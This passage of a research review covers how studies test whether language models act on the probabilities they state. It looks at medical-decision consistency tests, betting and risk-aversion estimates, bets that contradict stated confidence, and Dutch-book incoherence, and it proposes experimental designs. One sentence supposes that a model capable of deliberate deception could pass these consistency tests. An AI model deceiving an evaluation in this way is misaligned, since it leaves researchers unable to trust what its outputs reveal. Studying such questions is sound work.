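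For example, suppose a model reports a probability of 0.3 for each of 100 patients and diagnoses 20 of them as ill. If 12 of those 20 are ill but only 16 of the other 80 are, the decisions used information that the reported probability did not reflect. If the rate of illness is the same in both groups, the model passes even if that rate is far from 30%, because the test checks the link between report and action rather than accuracy. An agent that overweights losses, as in prospect theory, also passes, so a failure is not evidence of caution.

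The second test checks whether actions move with the reported probability. With two actions, the model should diagnose illness more often as the probability rises. With three, each action a has a weight d_a, which is how much more the action is worth when the patient is ill than when the patient is healthy. The average weight of the chosen actions should rise with the reported probability. Suppose the weights are 1 for diagnosing illness, 0.5 for deferring and 0 for ruling illness out. A model that does these 10%, 40% and 50% of the time at low probabilities has an average weight of 0.30. If the shares change to 50%, 40% and 10% at high probabilities, the average rises to 0.70. The researchers don't know the true weights, so they search for the set that gives the largest guaranteed rise from each fifth of the reported probabilities to the next. They call a positive result a pass and a negative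 one a violation.

They ran both tests on the four medical tasks from the previous section, with 200 patients per task, and asked for the probability and the decision in separate contexts. The middle column of the table shows how much better a statistical model predicted the true condition when given the decision as well as the reported probability.

| Model | Fall in prediction error from adding the decision | Smallest rise between fifths |
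|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high effort | 4.9% | 0.063 |
| GPT-5, minimal effort | 6.2% | 0.052 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 0.112 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% | 0.074 |

A formal test rejected independence in all 16 combinations of model and task, so every model's decisions reflected something that its reported probability did not. This extra component was small on average for every model except Llama, though it was larger in the heart disease task. The second test gave better results. Actions clearly rose with the reported probability in nine combinations. In six others, the data were compatible with no rise between some of the fifths, and in the last, Llama on feverish children, actions moved in the wrong direction.

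Variation between runs could account for part of the first result. Suppose a model's estimate for one patient is 0.3 when it reports and 0.4 when it decides. Each answer is a noisy reading of the same evidence, and two noisy readings together predict the true condition better than one. Smolin and Wilder applied a similar check to their own models, using a belief inferred from many answers instead of a single report. They found that the decisions of capable models usually added little predictive information beyond that belief.

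### Why a copied number passes

The researchers prove that their two tests are as strong as any such test can be. If a model passes both, some nearly rational agent who really held the reported probabilities would produce the same data. They compare passing to failing to disprove a belief, and note that a model capable of deliberate deception could also pass.

A model that computes its bets from a probability it has written down passes the test, because its bet adds no information about the outcome once that probability is known, and its willingness to bet rises with the probability. This is true even if the probability comes purely from habit, such as 80% for any project called a bridge and 30% for any project called a tunnel. Such a model may even do better than one with a real but unsteady estimate, whose decisions would seem to contain extra information because the estimate varies.

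Deferring on nearly every case can also help a model pass. For GPT-5 at minimal effort on the diabetes task, adding the decision improved predictions by 0.00%, and the smallest rise between fifths was also zero. Both figures fit the earlier suggestion that it deferred for nearly every patient.

Some philosophers would say that the difference between holding a probability and reliably computing from one hardly matters. Smolin and Wilder quote an interpretationist account by Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, on which a system has certain beliefs if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough. On this account, a model that always writes the same number for the same evidence and always acts on it has a belief, and writing the number is just how the belief guides its actions. But the number must also predict what the model does when nothing has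 prompted it to write one, for example when it orders materials for work that can start only once the bridge is open. A model that only copies a stated probability might not meet this condition.

### Bets that follow the number at the wrong threshold

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), models' decisions closely tracked the likelihoods of success they stated, but the models didn't use those numbers as a risk-neutral agent would. Each model received nine contracts in a row, each for a Python programming task. Success paid $1 and failure cost $1. The prompt told the model that its goal was to maximize profit, so the risk-neutral threshold for accepting a contract was a 50% likelihood of success. The model stated its likelihood of success and then its decision on a single line, without reasoning first.

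At any given balance, a single threshold on the stated likelihood accounted for nearly all of a model's decisions. The risk-aversion estimates are calculated from these thresholds. If the current balance has utility 0 and one dollar more has utility 1, a model that is indifferent at a stated likelihood of 0.6 must assign one dollar less a utility of −0.6/0.4, or −1.5. The standard measure of risk aversion, −u''/u', is the rate at which the utility curve bends relative to its slope. The simplest approximation gives 0.4 here and 4 × (threshold − 0.5) in general. A positive estimate therefore means only that the model's threshold was above 50%.

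The prompt may have encouraged this apparent risk aversion. It told the model to maximize profit, but also to decline any contract it wasn't confident about and to be more judicious if it had failed before. A model that followed the last two instructions would look risk-averse whatever its utility curve.

The estimates also rely on the stated likelihood being the one the model acts on. Claude Sonnet 3.5's results give some reason to doubt this. The researchers chose the tasks so that half were solvable. By the fifth contract, Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half of them, which is the right share, but its stated likelihood had fallen much less and was still too high on average. The researchers interpret this as strong risk aversion, but earlier failures may instead have affected the model's decisions more than its stated likelihood. In either case, someone who assumed that it was obeying the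 instruction to maximize profit would infer a lower credence from its choices than the one it wrote on the same line.

### Bets that contradict the number

One study comes closer to a plain instruction to be risk-neutral than the previous section allowed. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, told seven models to assume that their utility was linear, or in other runs logarithmic, and to bet up to $100 so as to maximize it. They began with a fair coin. If the market puts the chance of heads at 0.25, then $100 buys 400 tickets worth $1 each if the coin lands heads, and these are worth $200 on average. An agent with linear utility should stake everything on heads. With logarithmic utility, which is cautious, the best stake is a share

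(p − m)/(1 − m)

of the money, where p is the agent's credence and m the market price, so here it is a third. GPT-4o and both Gemini 2.5 models got every version right, and all but Gemma 2 9B always chose the correct side.

Pal and colleagues used forecasting questions from Metaculus that opened after the models' training data ended. They measured each model's confidence separately from its bets, either by asking for a number or by taking the probability the model gave to answering "true" rather than "false". Then they showed the model the market's probability and asked for a bet, stressing that the bet should follow the model's beliefs. Each model bet on the side implied by its confidence in at most 79% of cases, and the two GPT models mostly bet on the other side.

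Caution can't explain this, because a cautious agent stakes less or stays out but never backs the side it thinks is overpriced. Learning from the market can't explain it either, because a model that starts at 0.6 and moves part of the way towards a market price of 0.3 still has an estimate above 0.3 and should still buy. Random variation in the bets is also unlikely to be the main cause, since each model's choices of side under linear and logarithmic utility were about 90% correlated.

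A plausible explanation is that the models bet on whichever outcome they thought more likely and gave too little weight to the price. A model that believes an event has a 60% chance should bet against it when the market price implies 80%, but may bet for it because it thinks the event is more likely than not. Pal and colleagues leave open whether their measures of confidence miss what the models act on or the models have no fixed confidence to measure.

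Whatever the cause, these bets were not copies of the stated probability, but they followed neither the model's stated belief nor the instruction well enough to serve as a second measurement of belief. All seven models date from 2025 or earlier, and the strongest models in Smolin and Wilder's more recent experiment acted much more consistently.

### When models apply expected value

The gap between the coin and the forecasting questions also appears in *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, an anonymous submission to a 2026 machine learning conference. The paper prompted GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to score as high as possible on graduate-level science questions, where a refusal scored 0. When a correct answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 8, a risk-neutral model should answer only if its credence in being right exceeds 8/9.

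The researchers read 100 of the models' written answers and found an expected-value calculation in only four. In one of the others, a model gave its confidence as 0.95 and then argued that the possible loss outweighed the possible gain, although the expected score for answering was 0.95 − 0.40, or 0.55. When the researchers replaced the questions with four identical boxes, one of which held a prize, 95 of 100 answers used expected values.

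The clearest evidence comes from a scoring rule that gave no points for a correct answer and took away a point for a wrong one. Answering can never gain points under this rule, whatever the model's credence or attitude to risk. The models refused 93% to 99% of the time with the boxes, but only 6% to 42% of the time with the science questions. So misjudged confidence and caution can't explain all their mistakes on the questions, and the models often left the payoffs out of the decision.

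The model scored better when it answered in one prompt, stated its confidence in a second, and decided whether to submit the answer in a third that included the stated confidence. With the penalty of 8 points, its average score on the science questions rose from −3.47 to −1.31, where 1 is a perfect score. Asking for the same three steps within one prompt gave −3.43, almost no gain. Two later reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, also did better with separate prompts.

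This improvement is of limited use to an experimenter trying to learn a credence. The decision improves because the last prompt gives the model a probability and leaves it with something close to a lottery, so the bet repeats the stated confidence by construction. In the single prompt, the model had to supply its own probability and rarely calculated, and the decision was more independent but much worse.

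A model's bets can carry information about its confidence even when nobody asks for a probability. In a small pilot, *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025) told models to maximize a fictional currency and let them choose how much to stake on their answers. Answers with stakes of 40,000 coins or more were right about 99% of the time, and those with very small stakes were right much less often. A model that followed the instruction exactly would not have varied its stakes this way. If winnings are proportional to the stake, a risk-neutral agent puts everything on any bet that favours it and nothing on the rest, so its stake shows only whether its credence is above or below the break-even probability. The stakes in the pilot were more informative because the models behaved more like cautious bettors. An experimenter who wants risk-neutral bets should therefore fix the stake and vary the odds.

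### Incoherent numbers make incoherent bets

If a model computes its bets from stated probabilities, any inconsistency in those probabilities will reappear in the bets. Bruno de Finetti proved that a set of probabilities is coherent exactly when no combination of bets at those odds guarantees a profit. Such a combination is called a Dutch book. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, used this result to measure incoherence. They asked 15 models for the probability that a stock's next daily return would fall in certain ranges, covering 14 overlapping events per stock and asking each question in a separate context. Then they calculated the largest profit per unit staked that someone betting against the answers could guarantee.

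In one example, GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, gave a probability of 0.4000 that a stock's return would be up to one standard deviation below zero, and 0.3833 that it would be between zero and one standard deviation above. For the two ranges together, it gave 0.8167 instead of their sum, 0.7833. If tickets are priced at these probabilities, someone who buys a third of a ticket on each separate range and sells a third of a ticket on the combined range makes about 0.011 whatever the stock does.

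The guaranteed profit also equals the smallest change in probability that would make the answers coherent, measured by the answer that has to move furthest. For GPT-OSS-120B the average was 0.002, so its answers were usually within a fraction of a percentage point of coherence. For Mistral Small 3.2 it was 0.199, so on average at least one answer had to move by about 20 percentage points. The models differed far less in accuracy, although the more coherent ones also tended to be more accurate.

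When the person asking added an irrelevant remark, such as that their gut said about 70% or that they felt optimistic, GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence rose sharply, in some cases about tenfold. Asking about all 14 events in one prompt reduced the incoherence almost to zero. Repeating the questions and averaging the answers helped little, because 95% of the model's answers were identical every time.

This affects the check from the first section, in which an experimenter offers tickets on an event and on its opposite. Suppose a risk-neutral model outputs a probability of 0.55 for an event in one context and 0.40 for its opposite in another, and prices its tickets at 55 and 40. The prices add up to 95. An observer who assumes coherent credences will solve 0.55^a + 0.40^a = 1, infer a utility exponent of about 0.93, and wrongly conclude that the model is slightly risk-averse. Asking for both prices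 in one context would probably remove the discrepancy, but it would also let the model set the second price by subtracting the first from 100.

Coherent probabilities and consistent decisions are partly separate abilities. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* tests whether a model's overall probability of illness matches the weighted average of its probabilities for different kinds of patient. The mismatch was usually larger for the models than for a simple statistical predictor, and models that did well on the decision tests did not necessarily do well on this one.

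Incoherence could also help show how a model arrives at its bets. An experimenter could collect stated probabilities and ticket prices for the same 14 events and compare the errors. If the model sets the same combined range too high in both, one process probably produced both answers. If the ticket prices are coherent where the stated probabilities are not, the model can't have computed the prices from those probabilities. Andrews and Sarkar collected only probabilities, so this comparison remains to be made.

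### Designs that could separate the cases

For a model that gives a probability of 0.7 when asked about the bridge in a separate context, the table shows where its bets should switch from the ticket to the sure amount under two accounts of how it bets.

| What the experimenter does | Bet computed from a written number | Bet and number come from one estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Offers the bet in a new context and allows reasoning | About 0.7 | About 0.7 |
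| Offers the bet in a new context and allows only a one-word answer | No reliable switching point | About 0.7 |
| Puts 0.4 in the prompt as the model's own earlier estimate | 0.4 | Somewhere from 0.4 to 0.7 |

The tests for any utility function use a separate context so that the model can't copy a number it has already given, but the model can still write the number again while it reasons. In Smolin and Wilder's branching method, several answers continue from the same reasoning. An experimenter can ask for the probability in one branch and offer the bet in another, so that neither answer can copy the other. This works only if the shared reasoning doesn't contain a number, and Smolin and Wilder worded their prompt to avoid that.

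Forbidding written reasoning is the most direct way to prevent a visible calculation, but the direct prompt that Yamin and colleagues used asks for the probability first, so the decision can still depend on it. An experimenter should ask only for the decision, as Buchanan and Foster did with their investment portfolios, and present the options in both orders. If the model's switching point over many prices still matches the probability it states elsewhere, that would be the best evidence available from choices alone that the stated probability reflects something the model uses without writing it down. Even a match leaves some doubt, because stronger models may be able to do the multiplication silently. A mismatch would be harder to interpret, because many small models can't apply payoffs reliably without reasoning.

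The last step of the three-step prompts in *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* tells the model what its own confidence was, and an experimenter can change that figure. If a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 4, the threshold for answering is 0.8, so replacing 0.9 with 0.6 should make a model that relies on the written number withhold its answer. Testing several thresholds would show how much weight the model gives the written number. If the model's own estimate is 0.7, the written number is 0.4, and its bets switch at a threshold of 0.46, the written number has a weight of 0.8 and the model's own estimate 0.2.

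Substitution needs a control, because putting a probability in the prompt changed how readily models deferred in the medical experiments, even when the probability was their own estimate. The fair comparison is between a prompt containing the model's real number and one containing the altered number. A model that follows the altered number completely may still have had its own estimate and given it up because the prompt said it had already settled on 0.4. Substitution therefore shows the effect of a written number, and the one-word bets are needed to show whether anything takes its place when no number is written.
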